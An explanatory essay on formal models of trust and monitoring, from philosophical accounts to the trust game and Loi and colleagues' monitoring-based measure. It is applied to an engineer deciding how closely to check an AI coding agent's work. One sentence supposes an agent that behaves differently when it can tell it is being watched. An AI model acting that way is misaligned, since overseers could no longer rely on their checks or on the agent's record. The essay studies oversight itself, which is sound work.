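# Formal models of trust and reliance in the oversight of AI systems and other agents, and their limits

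## What trust, reliance and monitoring mean here

Trust is an attitude that a person or organisation takes towards another party when something they care about depends on that party. It always carries some risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if people had a guarantee that others would come through for them, they would have no need to trust. Philosophers have mostly asked what trust is and when it is justified, while economists and computer scientists have more often tried to measure it. Their formal models treat trust as a number that depends on how likely the other party is to succeed and on what there is to gain or lose. Some of these models also include the resources needed to check the other party's work, which makes them relevant to anyone deciding how closely to supervise an AI system's work.

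Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, point out that the philosophical literature hardly touches on what it means to trust someone to a greater or lesser degree, although people often say that they trust one colleague more than another, or that they have lost some of their trust in someone. People disagree about whether a single number can capture these degrees of trust, partly because they use the same few words to mean different things.

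### An engineer and a coding agent

Suppose an engineer asks an AI coding agent to rewrite the code that calculates customers' invoices. The agent changes several hundred lines, and the engineer must decide how many of them to read before the new code goes live.

She is the overseer, who hands over a task and may check it. The coding agent is the supervised agent. (Economists call the two parties "principal" and "agent", and philosophers call them "trustor" and "trustee".) She relies on the agent in the sense that her success depends on what it does, however she feels about it. Reading the changes is monitoring, and its planned cost is m. Her confidence, p, is the probability she assigns to the task succeeding, given the monitoring she plans. She gains G if the task succeeds and loses L if it fails.

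She can use these quantities to calculate an expected value, which is the gain times its probability minus the possible loss times its probability.

expected value = pG − (1 − p)L

Suppose working invoice code is worth $200 to her (G) and a fault would cost her $600 in refunds and repairs (L). If she reads nothing, her confidence is 0.7 and the expected value is 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 600 = −$40, so over many such tasks she would lose an average of $40 each time. If she reads everything, her confidence is 0.9 and the expected value is 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 600 = $120. The reading takes an hour of her time, worth $60, which leaves her $60 ahead. Before any cost of reading, she breaks even at a confidence of L/(G + L) = 600/800 = 0.75.

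Loi and colleagues adopt a definition of monitoring that includes both checking whether the work has gone as it should and stepping in when it has not. Running the tests by hand counts, and so does sending the code back with corrections. They include only behaviour that costs the overseer something, so they can express the total as a single sum. For example, three hours a week with a doctoral student can be priced using the supervisor's salary. Sanctions count if the overseer imposes them herself, at some cost, after finding a fault, but damage to a reputation from public opinion does not count if it happens without her help.

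Some precautions are borderline cases under this definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a parent who buys extra insurance before lending the car to a teenager, which seems compatible with trusting the teenager to drive. Similarly, the engineer might keep a backup of the old invoice code. She learns nothing from the backup about the quality of the agent's work, and the simplest way to represent it is as a smaller L.

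### Relying without trusting

The philosopher Katherine Hawley separates trust from reliance by noting that betrayal is a fitting response only where there was trust. Someone who relies on a shelf to hold a vase may well be disappointed when it gives way, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by the shelf. In Hawley's account, the difference depends on commitment. Someone who regularly eats a colleague's leftover lunch relies on the colleague to bring too much food, but the colleague has never undertaken to feed anyone. If the two start planning their lunches together, a commitment may develop, and then a day without food could call for an apology.

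Annette Baier argues that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill, so one can expect a selfish man to act selfishly, and depend on his doing so, without trusting him. Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive from affective trust. Predictive trust is reliance plus the belief that the other person will do the thing. Affective trust adds the expectation that they ought to do it and will do it for that reason, and only this kind can end in betrayal. The measures of trust described below come closest to predictive trust, and philosophers who think trust requires goodwill or commitment will say that they measure something else.

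The other standard case is Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his regular walks. They relied on him in the broad sense given above, although he had no idea that he was keeping time for them. Loi and colleagues define reliance more narrowly. They require that the two parties share a goal, that the overseer thinks success is possible and depends partly on the other's qualities, and that the relation concerns one goal over a limited time. Kant did not have the goal of setting clocks, so by their definition his neighbours did not rely on him. They also exclude a sadistic manager who sets an employee a task in order to humiliate him, certain that he will fail, because the manager has already given up on the task.

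Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that machinery can be relied on but "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", which leaves open whether a coding agent is machinery or an artificial agent. Loi and colleagues mean their account to apply to artificial agents as well as people, so they can count the engineer as relying on the coding agent only if they accept that it shares her goal of getting the invoice code right.

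### Putting a number on trust

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave the best-known definition of trust as a quantity in *Can we trust trust* (1988), where he defined it as a subjective probability, one party's own estimate of how likely another is to perform a particular action. Calling someone trustworthy means that this probability is "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation with him". *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) quotes this sentence in order to attack it.

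On Gambetta's account, how much trust is enough depends on people's tolerance for risk and on the circumstances. A soldier who walks about in a trench in sight of the enemy, counting on an unspoken truce, needs a great deal of trust because a mistake could get him killed. The engineer's break-even point also rises with the possible loss. If a fault in the invoices would cost $1,800 instead of $600, she needs a confidence of 0.9 instead of 0.75, even if her estimate of the agent has not changed.

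Castelfranchi and Falcone object that a bare probability leaves out the beliefs it is based on. In their example, an anxious father whose daughter is being taken home by a boy from school asks his son what the boy is like, how he was brought up and whether he is decent, rather than how likely an assault is. Doubts about someone's competence also call for different precautions from doubts about their willingness, even when the probability is the same. If an engineer's confidence in an agent is 0.7 because it is weak at arithmetic, she might write a clearer specification, but if it is 0.7 because she suspects the agent ignores instructions, she would do better to restrict what it can change. The objection does not undermine the expected-value calculation, which uses only p, but it is stronger when the engineer asks what would raise p.

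The economist Oliver Williamson argued that if trust is only a probability used in a calculation, the word adds nothing and economists should drop it. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that this would follow, but they deny that trust is only a probability.

Marsh, a computer scientist, wanted a number that a program could use when it decides whether to cooperate with another program. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, his doctoral thesis, puts trust on a scale from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. He leaves out +1 because it would mean blind trust, and someone who trusts blindly has stopped considering the other party. He distinguishes a general disposition to trust, trust in a particular agent, and trust in that agent in a particular situation. He would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, he remarks, but not to fly the plane. For the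 last of these he proposes a product:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust in the agent

The truster cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold:

threshold = importance × perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust)

With a utility of 0.8, an importance of 0.5 and a general trust of 0.7, situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.28. If perceived risk is 0.4 and perceived competence is 0.6, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.15. Trust exceeds the threshold, so the truster cooperates. Doubling the importance doubles both numbers, to 0.56 and about 0.31, and the decision stays the same. Importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so in this version it cannot change the decision unless the estimate of competence also depends on it, as in Marsh's rule for dealing with strangers.

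The multiplication also produces positive trust when two of the numbers are negative. A situation of utility −1 and full importance, with a wholly distrusted partner, yields a situational trust of +1, a value that Marsh's scale excludes. He noted this and several other anomalies and offered the formulas for others to correct. Looking back on the work in *Can We See It?*, he doubts that trust is a matter of probability at all, because people who trust each other do not flip a coin before every move.

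Marsh's distinction between importance and utility also bears on the word "stakes", which has more than one meaning in this literature. Winning at dice in Las Vegas would have enormous utility, he says, but playing has little importance, because nobody can rationally expect to win. In many discussions of trust, "stakes" means roughly how important an interaction is, or how much someone could lose by it. Loi and colleagues use it as shorthand for "staking expectation", the expected value S = pG − (1 − p)L. At a confidence of 0.9, the invoice task has stakes of $120 in their sense. So does a task with a gain of $800 and a possible loss of $6,000 (720 − 600 = 120), although most people would say that the engineer has far more at stake in the second task.

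### The trust game

Experimental economists measure trust by what people do with money. The standard design comes from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). Two anonymous players each start with $10. The first mover decides how much to send to the second mover, and the experimenters triple whatever she sends. The second mover then decides how much to send back, and the game ends. Economists take the amount the first mover sends as the measure of her trust.

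If both players care only about their own money, and each knows this of the other, the first mover should send nothing, because the second mover would gain by keeping whatever he received. Both then finish with the $10 they began with. If the first mover instead sends all $10, the second mover holds $40 and can return $20, which leaves each of them with $20, twice what they started with.

According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary of the experiment for students, 30 of the 32 first movers sent money. The average amount sent was $5.16, and the average amount returned was about 50 cents less. Of the 28 second movers whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. In a second round, new players saw a report of these results before they played. The average amount sent barely rose, to $5.36,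 but first movers got back an average of $1.10 more than they had sent.

Economists have since run the game many times, and Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. It is less settled what the amount sent measures. A first mover may send money because she expects some of it back or, as EconPort's *Investment Game* notes, because she is glad for a stranger to have it. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, observe that the average return is around zero, so if people saw sending purely as an investment, they would keep making bad investments. The amount sent can therefore overstate the sender's confidence in getting anything back.

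### Why monitoring drops out

The engineer's main decision is how much to check, and none of these measures represents that decision. Gambetta's definition, which *Theoretical Foundations of Trust* quotes, mentions monitoring only to exclude it. The truster forms the probability "before he can monitor such action", or regardless of whether he ever could. In the example, the definition covers the 0.7 that the engineer gives to unread code, but not the rise to 0.9 when she reads it.

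Marsh's formulas take utility, importance, risk, competence and past trust as inputs, but not the resources that checking requires. He cites work on business relationships in which a benefit of trust is that it reduces the need for monitoring, but he gives this reduction no variable. Loi and colleagues find the same gap in Marsh and Dibben's later formalisation, from 2005, which includes degrees of trust but not monitoring.

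The trust game deliberately leaves out monitoring. Berg and colleagues wanted to see whether people would send money without the usual safeguards, so they ruled out reputation, binding agreements and the threat of punishment. The first mover cannot spend any of her $10 on watching or correcting the second mover. Loi and colleagues conclude that the amount sent cannot be used to measure trust in which monitoring varies.

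Suppose two engineers give the same invoice task to the same coding agent, and each has a confidence of 0.7 in its work before reading it. One then reads every line, while the other deploys the code unread. They agree on Gambetta's probability, could agree on every input to Marsh's formulas, and have entrusted the agent with the same thing. Yet many people would say that the second engineer trusts the agent more. Baier held that trust "itself involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who trusts another person to drive straight home from work but then secretly follows the car all the way, and so no longer seems to trust them. Loi and colleagues base their measure of trust on this intuition. For the same expected value, an overseer who plans to spend less on monitoring trusts more.

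## Measuring trust by how little one monitors

Loi and colleagues measure what they call the intensity of trust, which is how much one overseer trusts one supervised agent with one task. It leaves out how many people she trusts and how many tasks she trusts each of them with. The measure ranges from 0 to 1, equals 1 when the overseer plans no monitoring, and falls as she plans to spend more on it. How quickly it falls depends on what she expects to get from the agent's work.

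### Two earlier models

The idea of calculating trust from saved effort is older than this model. *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (Taddeo, 2010) examined trust between computer programs, such as those that buy and sell goods for their owners, and called it "e-trust". Because such programs have no feelings and follow known decision rules, Taddeo hoped that the basic features of trust would be easier to find among them than among people. A buying program checks the success rate of a seller's past actions and trusts the seller only if that rate exceeds a threshold. The threshold must be high enough that relying on the seller is likely to turn out better than doing the job alone. The buyer cannot yet trust a seller with no record, although the two may still trade.

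Taddeo treats trust as a property of the purchase and not as a relation between the two programs. Otherwise, she argues, trusting someone to sell goods on eBay would mean trusting them to be a good lawyer or astronaut as well. When a purchase has this property, the buyer saves effort twice, because it neither does the work itself nor supervises the seller. She therefore calculates the level of trust, y, from the share of its resources that the buyer uses, x:

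y = (1 − 2x)³

A buyer that uses none of its resources has a trust of 1, one that uses half has a trust of 0, and one that uses everything has a trust of −1, which is complete distrust. Using a quarter gives a trust of 0.125. The cube represents the influence of the surroundings, and Taddeo allows other odd powers, with higher ones for friendlier surroundings. With a fifth power, using a quarter gives a trust of about 0.03 instead of 0.125.

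This formula includes neither the gain nor the possible loss. Loi and colleagues object to this omission and to the threshold, which they consider ad hoc. They add that Taddeo does not explain how a belief and a quantity of resources combine into a number without units.

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò's *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (2019) distinguishes two things that people call trust before introducing its own measure. Simple trust is the willingness to rely on someone without gathering more information about them. Reflective trust is the belief that someone is trustworthy, meaning that there are good reasons to rely on them without gathering more information. Someone who has both has "paradigmatic" trust, but it is possible to have only one. Two co-workers whose countries have fought a war may each conclude from experience that the other is trustworthy, yet keep checking on each other. Conversely,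 a data scientist may rely on an AI product to serve her client's business goals without checking whether it does, because she does not know the business well enough to judge.

In this scheme, reflective trust has degrees because a belief can be more or less confident, but an overseer either has simple trust or lacks it. The later model starts from a footnote in which Ferrario and colleagues argue that a program assessing another should consider the benefit of success, the harm of failure and the cost of control, as well as the success rate that Taddeo's programs use. The later model calls these three added quantities G, L and m. Ferrario and colleagues also drop Taddeo's requirement that trustworthiness be a "guarantee" of good performance, and require only that the overseer be confident enough for unsupervised reliance to be worthwhile on average.

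### Planned monitoring and perceived reliability

In the 2023 model, reliance covers only one shared goal over a limited time, so a long working relationship is a series of separate relations, each with its own level of trust.

The overseer sets the planned cost of monitoring, m, at the start of each task. The time she spent choosing the agent, for example by reading references, is not part of m. If she becomes worried halfway through and adds checks, m stays the same, but the experience may change how much monitoring she plans for the next task.

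The overseer estimates the gain and the possible loss herself, counting only what follows from the task succeeding or failing. These need not be selfish. For example, a doctor who cares about her patient gains when the patient recovers. But if someone threatens to punish the overseer unless she hands over the task, avoiding the punishment is not part of G, because she avoids it whether or not the agent succeeds.

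Her confidence depends on the monitoring she plans. A professor who plans to meet a doctoral student every week will start out more confident than if she planned to leave the student alone. The function p(m) gives the confidence she would have at each possible level of monitoring. Loi and colleagues call this function "perceived reliability" and use "confidence" only for its value at the level she chooses. The student's perceived reliability has risen if the professor becomes more confident without changing the schedule, but not if she becomes more confident because she scheduled more meetings.

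The stakes now depend on monitoring too:

S(m) = p(m)G − (1 − p(m))L

This is the expected value before the overseer pays for the monitoring.

The same spending can produce different amounts of confidence in different circumstances. Spending $30,000 on a professor's supervision might give a 60% chance of a finished dissertation but only a 5% chance of an article in a top journal. The same $30,000 buys more hours in a country where professors earn less. Spending $1,000 on surveillance achieves more once the equipment becomes cheaper, and less among workers who resent control and try to undermine it. Loi and colleagues call these circumstances the context, which also includes G and L.

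### Two axioms

Trust, in this model, is a property of reliance relations with positive stakes, and it obeys two axioms:

M1: for a given function p(m), the more the overseer monitors, the less she trusts.

M2: for a given level of monitoring, the greater the stakes, the more she trusts.

Both axioms hold the context fixed, and G and L are part of the context, so the stakes in M2 can differ only if perceived reliability differs. M2 therefore means that an overseer trusts an agent more if she thinks it would do better under the same monitoring. Despite the word "stakes", it does not imply that she trusts more when there is more to lose.

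M1 needs its opening clause because monitoring usually makes the overseer more confident. If more confidence always meant more trust, she could increase her trust in the agent by watching it more closely. The axioms prevent this by counting only changes in the function p(m) toward trust, not confidence she gains by monitoring more closely.

An overseer can trust an agent in this sense without believing that it is trustworthy. Trust here combines an estimate of success with an intention to forgo some monitoring, and that intention may come from something other than such a belief. Loi and colleagues mention that an agent's conscientiousness can be a special kind of reason not to monitor it, but their formulas include no such reasons.

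### Deriving the measure

The axioms fix only the direction in which trust moves. To get a number, Loi and colleagues consider an overseer who adds a small amount, dm, to her planned monitoring, and they assume that her trust, t, falls in proportion to it. Trust has no units and dm is a sum of money, so whatever multiplies dm must be "per dollar". One divided by the stakes has the right units. They also let the fall depend on how much trust is left, which gives the equation

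dt/dm = −t^q / S(m), with t(0) = 1

Dividing by S(m) means that a dollar of monitoring lowers trust less when the overseer expects more from the task. Spending $1,000 on checks is a minor precaution for a task with an expected value of $1 million, but heavy supervision if the expected value is $2,000. The starting value, t(0) = 1, means that full trust involves no monitoring.

To solve the equation, one collects the terms in t on one side:

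t^(−q) dt = −dm / S(m)

Integrating from no monitoring up to the planned level gives (t^(1−q) − 1)/(1 − q) on the left. On the right it gives −I(m), where I(m) is the integral of 1/S from 0 to m. Rearranging these gives the measure of trust:

t = [1 + (q − 1)I(m)]^(−1/(q − 1))

When q is 2, this simplifies to t = 1/(1 + I(m)). As q approaches 1, it approaches e^(−I(m)).

The integral makes trust depend on how well the overseer thinks the agent would do at every level of monitoring below the one she chose. The integral can only grow as m grows. The seemingly simpler ratio of monitoring to stakes, m/S(m), can break M1. If a little more checking would greatly increase the stakes, the ratio would fall as monitoring rose, and trust would appear to go up.

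The parameter q controls how quickly trust falls as monitoring increases. Trust t starts at 1, where t^q is also 1 for any q, so the first few dollars of monitoring have almost the same effect whatever q is. Once trust has dropped below 1, a higher q makes t^q smaller, and further monitoring reduces trust by less. Loi and colleagues require q to be greater than 1 because the formula with q below 1 breaks down once monitoring becomes large enough.

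They acknowledge that infinitely many expressions could replace t^q / S(m), and they choose this one because it is the simplest product of powers with the right units. No experiment or further principle supports it over the alternatives.

### A worked example

Loi and colleagues give the example of Claire, a chief executive who wants her employees to complete an innovation project. She expects to gain $150,000 if they succeed and lose $100,000 if they fail. She plans to spend $65,000 on monitoring. Without monitoring, her confidence would be 0.6.

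Claire believes that enough monitoring would make success practically certain. For overseers like her, the model uses a straight line that rises until it reaches 1:

p(m) = (m + L + ε) / (G + L)

The number ε (epsilon) equals the stakes without monitoring, so it can be calculated from Claire's confidence in that case. Her confidence is 0.6, so ε is 0.6 × 150,000 − 0.4 × 100,000, or $50,000. At $65,000 of monitoring, her confidence is (65,000 + 100,000 + 50,000)/250,000 = 0.86, and the stakes are 0.86 × 150,000 − 0.14 × 100,000 = $115,000.

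Along the straight line, S(m) is m + ε, and the integral of 1/S is the natural logarithm of (m + ε)/ε. For Claire this is ln(115,000/50,000), or about 0.83. With q = 2, her trust is 1/(1 + 0.83), or about 0.55, which Loi and colleagues read as 55% of full trust. Claire is very confident that the project will succeed, but part of that confidence comes from the monitoring. Her trust would be about 0.43 if q were close to 1 and about 0.61 if q were 3.

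Along the straight line, each dollar that Claire spends on monitoring raises the stakes by one dollar, until she reaches certainty at $100,000. After paying for the monitoring, she expects to be $50,000 ahead whether she spends nothing, $65,000 or $100,000, so on these numbers she has no financial reason to prefer one plan to another. The model measures the trust in the plan she has chosen, but it doesn't determine how much she should monitor.

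The example can also test the axioms if we replace the team with one that Claire thinks would do worse if left alone but responds very well to supervision. Her confidence would be 0.45 without monitoring and would rise linearly to 0.9 at $65,000. The stakes at $65,000 are now $125,000 instead of $115,000, and M2 requires her to trust this team more than the first. The formula gives about 0.43, which is less than for the first team. The formula's result seems better, because Claire has good reason to be wary of a team she cannot leave alone. M2 should compare perceived reliability at every level of monitoring up to the planned one.

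The starting value causes a more awkward conflict. If Claire plans no monitoring, her trust is 1 whether her confidence is 0.41 or 0.99, although M2 requires more trust at 0.99. Loi and colleagues describe someone so bad at taking in corrections that supervising him is a waste of money, so the overseer gives him only simple tasks and lets him do them his own way. They expect the measure to be low for untrustworthy agents, because the overseer has little confidence in them. But if she spends nothing on monitoring and the simple tasks have positive stakes, the formula gives him full trust.

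### A larger possible loss

Suppose Claire's project becomes more dangerous, so failure would cost $140,000 instead of $100,000. The gain, her unmonitored confidence and her planned monitoring stay the same. Now ε is 0.6 × 150,000 − 0.4 × 140,000 = $34,000, and the integral is ln(99,000/34,000), or about 1.07. Her trust falls from 0.55 to 0.48.

Claire has exposed herself to a larger loss without adding any checks. Many people would say that this takes more trust in her employees. Loi and colleagues note that Baier's early work on trust emphasised accepting vulnerability, and economists who use the trust game measure trust by the amount at risk. On either view, Claire's trust should not have gone down.

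The choice of a straight line explains a small part of the fall in Claire's trust. The line's slope is 1/(G + L), so a larger possible loss makes it flatter, and the same $65,000 now brings her confidence to only 0.82. Nothing about her employees or methods explains why her monitoring would become less effective. Most of the fall happens because the stakes are an expected value, which shrinks when the possible loss grows. Even if her confidence at $65,000 stayed at 0.86, her trust would drop to about 0.50.

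This result is partly defensible, since Claire now expects less from the project and the same monitoring is larger relative to what she expects. The measure also fits intuition when the whole task grows. If the gain and the possible loss both doubled and Claire still spent $65,000, her trust would rise to about 0.67. The measure goes against common intuition only when the danger grows and the benefit does not. This happens, for example, when an engineer moves a coding agent from a test system to a live one, where the same useful change could do far more damage.

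### Checking that costs almost nothing

Suppose new software cuts the cost of Claire's monitoring from $65,000 to $650, with the original gain and loss. She sees just as much of her employees' work and intervenes just as often. Her confidence is still 0.86 and the stakes are still $115,000, but her trust rises from 0.55 to 0.99. If she spent $1,000 to check everything and became certain of success, her trust would still be about 0.99.

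Very few people would call this almost complete trust. M1 is plausible when spending more money means closer scrutiny, but when the price of scrutiny changes, spending no longer shows how close the scrutiny is. The model counts only behaviour that costs the overseer something, so inspection counts for less as its price falls, and for nothing once it is free. The engineer with the invoice code would be in Claire's position if a second program could check the agent's work as well as she can for 60 cents instead of $60.

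### Comparing only within a context

Loi and colleagues can answer both cases, because they recommend treating comparisons of trust as meaningful only when the context is the same. The possible loss is part of the context, so Claire's 0.48 and 0.55 cannot be compared, and they do not show that she trusts her employees less when she could lose $140,000. Loi and colleagues also count cheaper surveillance equipment as a change in context, so the rise to 0.99 is not a rise in trust either.

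This reply protects the model from contradiction but makes it considerably less useful. An overseer often wants to know whether she trusts an agent enough to give it a more dangerous task, or whether she trusts it more than she did before she bought better tools. The model cannot compare her trust across these situations. The same problem can arise with two overseers of the same team, because G and L are subjective estimates. If one manager thinks a failure would cost $100,000 and the other thinks $140,000, their contexts differ, so the model cannot compare their trust.

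The rule even limits what one of Loi and colleagues' own illustrations can show. They depict a working relationship as a series of three tasks, each with less planned monitoring and more trust than the last. The tasks have different goals, and they point out elsewhere that a change of goal normally changes the gain and the possible loss. The series can show growing trust only if the gain, the possible loss and the rest of the context happen to stay the same.

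Within one context, the axioms can settle easy comparisons without the formula. For example, if two overseers see the agent in the same way, the one who monitors less trusts it more. The formula is useful when the axioms give opposite answers. Suppose Claire's deputy thinks more highly of the team than she does, with an unmonitored confidence of 0.64, but plans to spend $80,000 on monitoring, compared with Claire's $65,000. With q = 2, the deputy's trust is about 0.54, slightly below Claire's 0.55.

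That ranking depends on the equation, which Loi and colleagues chose for its simplicity. One could replace 1/S(m) with G/S(m)², which has the same units and also makes trust fall more slowly when the stakes are greater. With this change and q = 2, Claire's trust is about 0.37 and the deputy's is about 0.41, so the deputy trusts more. The axioms give no reason to prefer either equation. So in the comparisons where an overseer would need the formula, the result can depend on a choice made for mathematical convenience.

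### Large losses and small gains

The measure is undefined for the engineer with the invoice code. The integral starts from zero monitoring and requires positive stakes all the way up, but her stakes without monitoring are −$40. The formula therefore gives no level of trust for her when she reads every line, or for her colleague who deploys the code unread. The definition of trust requires positive stakes only at the level of monitoring that the overseer plans. The engineer's stakes after reading everything are $120, so by the definition she trusts the agent to some degree, but the formula gives no number for that degree.

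If a fault cost the engineer $300 instead of $600, the stakes without monitoring would be $50 and the measure would work. Assuming her confidence rises linearly from 0.7 to 0.9 as she reads and q is 2, her trust would be about 0.60 and her colleague's would be 1, which fits the intuition that the colleague trusts the agent more.

The measure exists only if unmonitored confidence exceeds the break-even point, L/(G + L). This condition is demanding when the possible loss is much larger than the gain. Suppose an agent can tidy up a database, which would save the engineer $1,000, but might delete customer records, which would cost her $100,000. The possible loss is 100 times the gain, so her unmonitored confidence must be above 100/101, or about 0.99. If it is 0.98, leaving the agent alone would cost her $1,020 on average. Checks that raise her confidence to 0.999 would turn this into an expected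 gain of $899, before the cost of checking. She can sensibly give the agent the task and check its work, even though the measure does not exist for her trust in it.

Just above the threshold, a very small change in confidence changes the measure greatly. For the straight line with $100 of monitoring and q = 2, an unmonitored confidence of 0.991 gives a trust of about 0.57, and 0.995 gives about 0.84. An engineer would need a very long record of similar tasks to tell these two probabilities apart.

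Loi and colleagues state in a footnote that the gain must be greater than the loss, which would exclude the database task. Their argument assumes that the overseer's confidence equals one half at some level of monitoring, which need not be true of an overseer who starts above 0.99. The argument does apply to the S-shaped curves they offer for tasks where no amount of monitoring brings certainty. They define these curves so that confidence without monitoring is below one half, and the stakes can therefore be positive only if the gain exceeds the loss.

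They also allow for relations in which the stakes become positive only above some minimum level of monitoring. The integral could start at that level, but trust would then equal 1 for an overseer who already monitors that much, so full trust would no longer mean no monitoring.

The measure gives no number for overseers who cannot risk leaving an agent alone, who are those with the most to lose compared with what they gain. A defender might answer that these overseers do not trust the agent, so a missing number is the right result. This is reasonable as a description of how people use the word "trust", but some of these overseers check far more than others, and some think far better of the agent, and the measure cannot distinguish between them.

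### Finding a value for q

In Claire's example, q = 2 is an assumption. To estimate q for a real overseer, Loi and colleagues propose asking her how much she would trust the agent at two very low levels of monitoring, such as $100 and $200. The two answers show how quickly the fall in trust slows down, and q can be calculated from that rate.

This would be very hard in practice, because q has almost no effect on the first few dollars. At $200 of monitoring, Claire's trust should be 0.996024 if q is 2 and 0.996016 if q is close to 1. Nobody can report their own trust to six decimal places. If Claire rounded both of her answers to 99%, the calculation would give a q of 2,499, and if she rounded both to 100%, it would give −1, which the model does not allow.

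Asking about larger sums would help, because at $65,000 Claire might be able to express the difference between 0.43 and 0.61. The approximation that Loi and colleagues use works only for small amounts, but an experimenter could put Claire's answer into the trust formula and solve for q directly. The experimenter would then be asking Claire for the number that the model was supposed to supply. If people can report how much they trust someone, it is unclear why the formula is needed, and if they cannot, their answers are a poor basis for q.

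This circularity need not make the formula useless. An experimenter could estimate q from Claire's answer at $65,000 and then test whether it predicts her answers at $20,000 and $90,000. If it did, the formula would yield information that Claire had not put into it. The result might still be hard to interpret if q varies between people. Two overseers with the same beliefs, gains and losses, and monitoring plan would then have different levels of trust, and the model does not explain what that difference would be. If q is the same for everyone, its exact value affects only the percentages and not the ranking, because for any fixed q a larger integral means less trust.

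## Estimated reliability and the decision to check

An overseer can decide whether to check a piece of work by weighing her confidence in the unchecked work, the possible loss, how much effort a check takes, and how accurate it is. She does not need to measure her trust in the agent. The simplest calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same whether or not anyone checks its work, but an agent that can tell when someone is watching may behave differently.

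### When a check pays for itself

Let k be the cost of one check, and d the chance that the check finds and repairs a failure if there is one. Here p is the overseer's confidence before any check, which Loi and colleagues would write as p(0). The work fails with probability 1 − p, so a check prevents a failure with probability (1 − p)d, and each prevented failure saves her L. She should check when

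(1 − p)dL > k

Reading all the invoice code raised the engineer's confidence from 0.7 to 0.9. It removed two thirds of the failures, so d is 2/3. On average it saves her 0.3 × 2/3 × 600 = $120 and costs $60, so she should read the code. A repaired failure also brings her the gain of $200, so the full benefit is 0.3 × 2/3 × 800 = $160, which equals the rise in her expected value from −$40 to $120. Because the rule leaves out G, anyone following it will skip checks slightly too often, but the error is small when the possible loss is much larger than the gain.

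Under this rule, she should check whenever the agent's failure rate is above k/(dL). If the possible loss is $2,000, a check costs $30 and d is 0.8, the threshold is 30/1,600, or about 1 failure in 53 tasks. If the possible loss is $2 million, the threshold is about 1 in 53,000.

Neither d nor k is fixed. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the quality of human review can fall when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure. If the engineer's d dropped from 0.8 to 0.4 because she was reading every change, each check would be worth half as much, and the threshold would double to about 1 failure in 27. As for k, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of 17 software developers, found that money and computing costs mattered little in their decisions about how to oversee their agents. Most of them worked at well-resourced technology firms,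 so their k was probably mostly time and attention. They also delegated fairly small tasks, which are easier to review afterwards than long ones.

### From a clean record to a probability

The rule needs a value for p, and the natural place to look for one is the agent's record. Suppose the agent has some fixed long-run success rate, r, and the engineer starts out treating every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If the rate is r, the chance of n successes in a row is rⁿ, and averaging this over all values of r gives 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 successes in a row is 1/(n + 2) by the same reasoning. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next task succeeds, given that the first n did:

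p = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

With no record, her confidence is 1/2. After 10 successes it is about 0.92, and after 52 it is about 0.98.

Her estimate of the failure rate is therefore 1/(n + 2), which she can put into the checking rule. With L = $2,000, k = $30 and d = 0.8, a check is worth 1,600/53 = $30.19 after 51 clean tasks and 1,600/54 = $29.63 after 52, when it is first worth less than it costs. If L is $2 million, reaching that point takes about 53,000 clean tasks, or more than 14 years at ten tasks a day.

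A single failure means she must check many more tasks before she can stop. With one failure in n tasks, the estimated failure rate is 2/(n + 2), and she needs to check 105 tasks in total.

These numbers depend on the uniform prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to very good and very bad agents. With it, the estimated failure rate after n clean tasks is 0.5/(n + 1), and checking stops being worthwhile after 26 tasks instead of 52. As long as the agent never fails, the Jeffreys estimate stays at about half the uniform one, although more data would normally make the choice of prior matter less. An engineer who already knows how similar agents perform should build that into her prior instead of starting from either of these.

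The figure of 52 also assumes the record is correct. A check with a d of 0.8 misses one failure in five, so some of the tasks she recorded as clean may have failed. If she never learns about the failures her checks miss, she needs 65 clean results before she can stop.

An average also doesn't show how uncertain she is. To estimate how bad the agent might be, she can find the failure rate that would make her clean record surprising. An agent with failure rate f completes n tasks without failing with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives f ≈ 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 52 clean tasks the bound is nearly 6%, about three times the average estimate.

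| Possible loss | Clean tasks before checking stops paying, using the average | Clean tasks needed, using the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 52 | about 160 |
| $20,000 | 532 | about 1,600 |
| $2 million | about 53,000 | about 160,000 |

The average is the right figure for an overseer who only wants to keep her total loss low over many tasks, because the expected loss is proportional to the failure rate. The bound suits someone who must promise a customer that the failure rate is below some level, or who could not survive even one such loss.

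### How a clean record can mislead

If the engineer stops checking after 52 clean tasks, she adds nothing more to her record, so her estimate stays at 53/54 unless she learns of failures in some other way, such as from customer complaints. An agent that fails 5% of the time has about a 7% chance of completing 52 tasks without a failure. If she stops checking such an agent, she saves $30 per task but loses an average of $80 per task to failures that checking would have prevented.

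The checking rule counts only what a check saves on the present task, not what the overseer learns from it for later tasks. An overseer who expects thousands more tasks should therefore keep checking for longer than the rule prescribes.

Her record may also cover the wrong tasks. Perhaps she checked only the changes that looked suspicious, or the agent has moved from domestic invoices to foreign ones, or its developer has replaced the underlying model. The formula for p assumes that every task is drawn from the same pool, but in each of these cases the next task comes from a different one.

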